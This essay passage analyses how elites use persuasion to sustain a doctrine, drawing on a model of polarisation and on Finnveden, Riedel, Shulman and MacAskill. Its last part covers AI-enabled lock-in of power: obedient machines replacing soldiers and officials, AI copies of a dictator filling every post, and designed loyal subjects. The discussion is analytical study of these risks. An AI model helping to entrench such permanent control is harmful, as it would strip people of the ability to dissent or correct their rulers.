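*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how a ruling elite would use this power in a democracy. The public is divided between two policies, and the elite needs a majority for whichever one it prefers, which can change from one period to the next. The elite can pay to change people's minds, but the cost per person rises with the number of people it has to persuade.

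An elite that expects to change its mind prefers a divided public to a unanimous one. If 80 per cent of people support today's policy, the elite would have to move 30 per cent of the population to reverse it. If 52 per cent support it, moving 2 per cent is enough. When the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the share of people moved, as in Kunievsky's numerical examples, the larger shift costs 225 times as much. The elite therefore never moves opinion away from an even split, and it moves opinion towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

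Competition between two elites can produce the opposite result. If a rival will hold power next, the present elite may build a majority too large for the rival to overturn. In the two-period version of the model, a 70 per cent majority is safe if the rival would pay to move at most 20 per cent of the population. If persuasion becomes four times cheaper, the rival would pay to move up to 40 per cent, and a safe majority must be at least 90 per cent. If the rival would pay to move more than half the population, even unanimous support can be overturned.

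The model is not based on data, and dictators often don't need majority support. It also assumes that the elite's preferred policy keeps changing, so it can't show that a ruler devoted to one doctrine would want to alter it. But it shows why a persuasion system might endanger the doctrine it was built to protect. Anyone who took control of the system, such as a reformer or coup leader, could use it to win the public over to something else.

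Changing course would still cause problems for rulers, as it did for China's government when it reversed its pandemic propaganda. Rulers could reduce these problems by adopting a doctrine that was mostly about trusting the party and had little to do with particular policies. Such a doctrine might last a very long time, because almost nothing the party did would contradict it, but the party's founders might conclude that little of their own creed had survived.

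### Doing without persuasion

Rulers who could replace their soldiers and officials with obedient machines would have less reason to persuade anyone. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, an institution that dominated the world might need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, organising a serious rival or settling in space beyond its control.

MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s, or training an AI that closely imitated him. Copies of Stalin could then have filled every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy might care more about its own happiness than that of the others, and a thousand Stalins might all want to be in charge. Newly designed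 AI systems could avoid this problem if their makers knew how to give them unselfish goals.

Rulers with the technology to design subjects who agree with them wouldn't need persuasion. MacAskill says the same technology could freeze a society's values even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation takes over, and moral progress may work similarly. Parents who could choose their children's values might unintentionally end that progress.

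These possibilities make permanent mass persuasion less important, but temporary persuasion could still matter. Until a state has reliable machines, it needs people to guard its prisons and build its AI. It might have to keep them loyal for only a few decades, which is much less than premise 4 requires. After that, a church would still want sincere human believers, and so might a ruler who cared about the doctrine for its own sake.

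Subjects designed to be loyal must also be loyal to something specific, such as the ruler or the doctrine. Subjects made to agree with the ruler will follow when the ruler adopts a new doctrine, but those made to agree with the doctrine may turn against a ruler who departs from it. A ruler who wanted to stay in power would therefore have reason to prefer subjects who agree with the ruler.

MacAskill suggests that people may eventually be able to modify their own minds as well, and that a religious zealot might choose never to doubt again. A church could require this of its clergy, and a party could require it of its leaders. That would be the most direct way to secure premise 6, since no foreign news or disappointing census could change their minds. But party leaders would still have to interpret the doctrine, for example by deciding who counts as a worker, and two leaders incapable of doubt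 might disagree and never settle the dispute.
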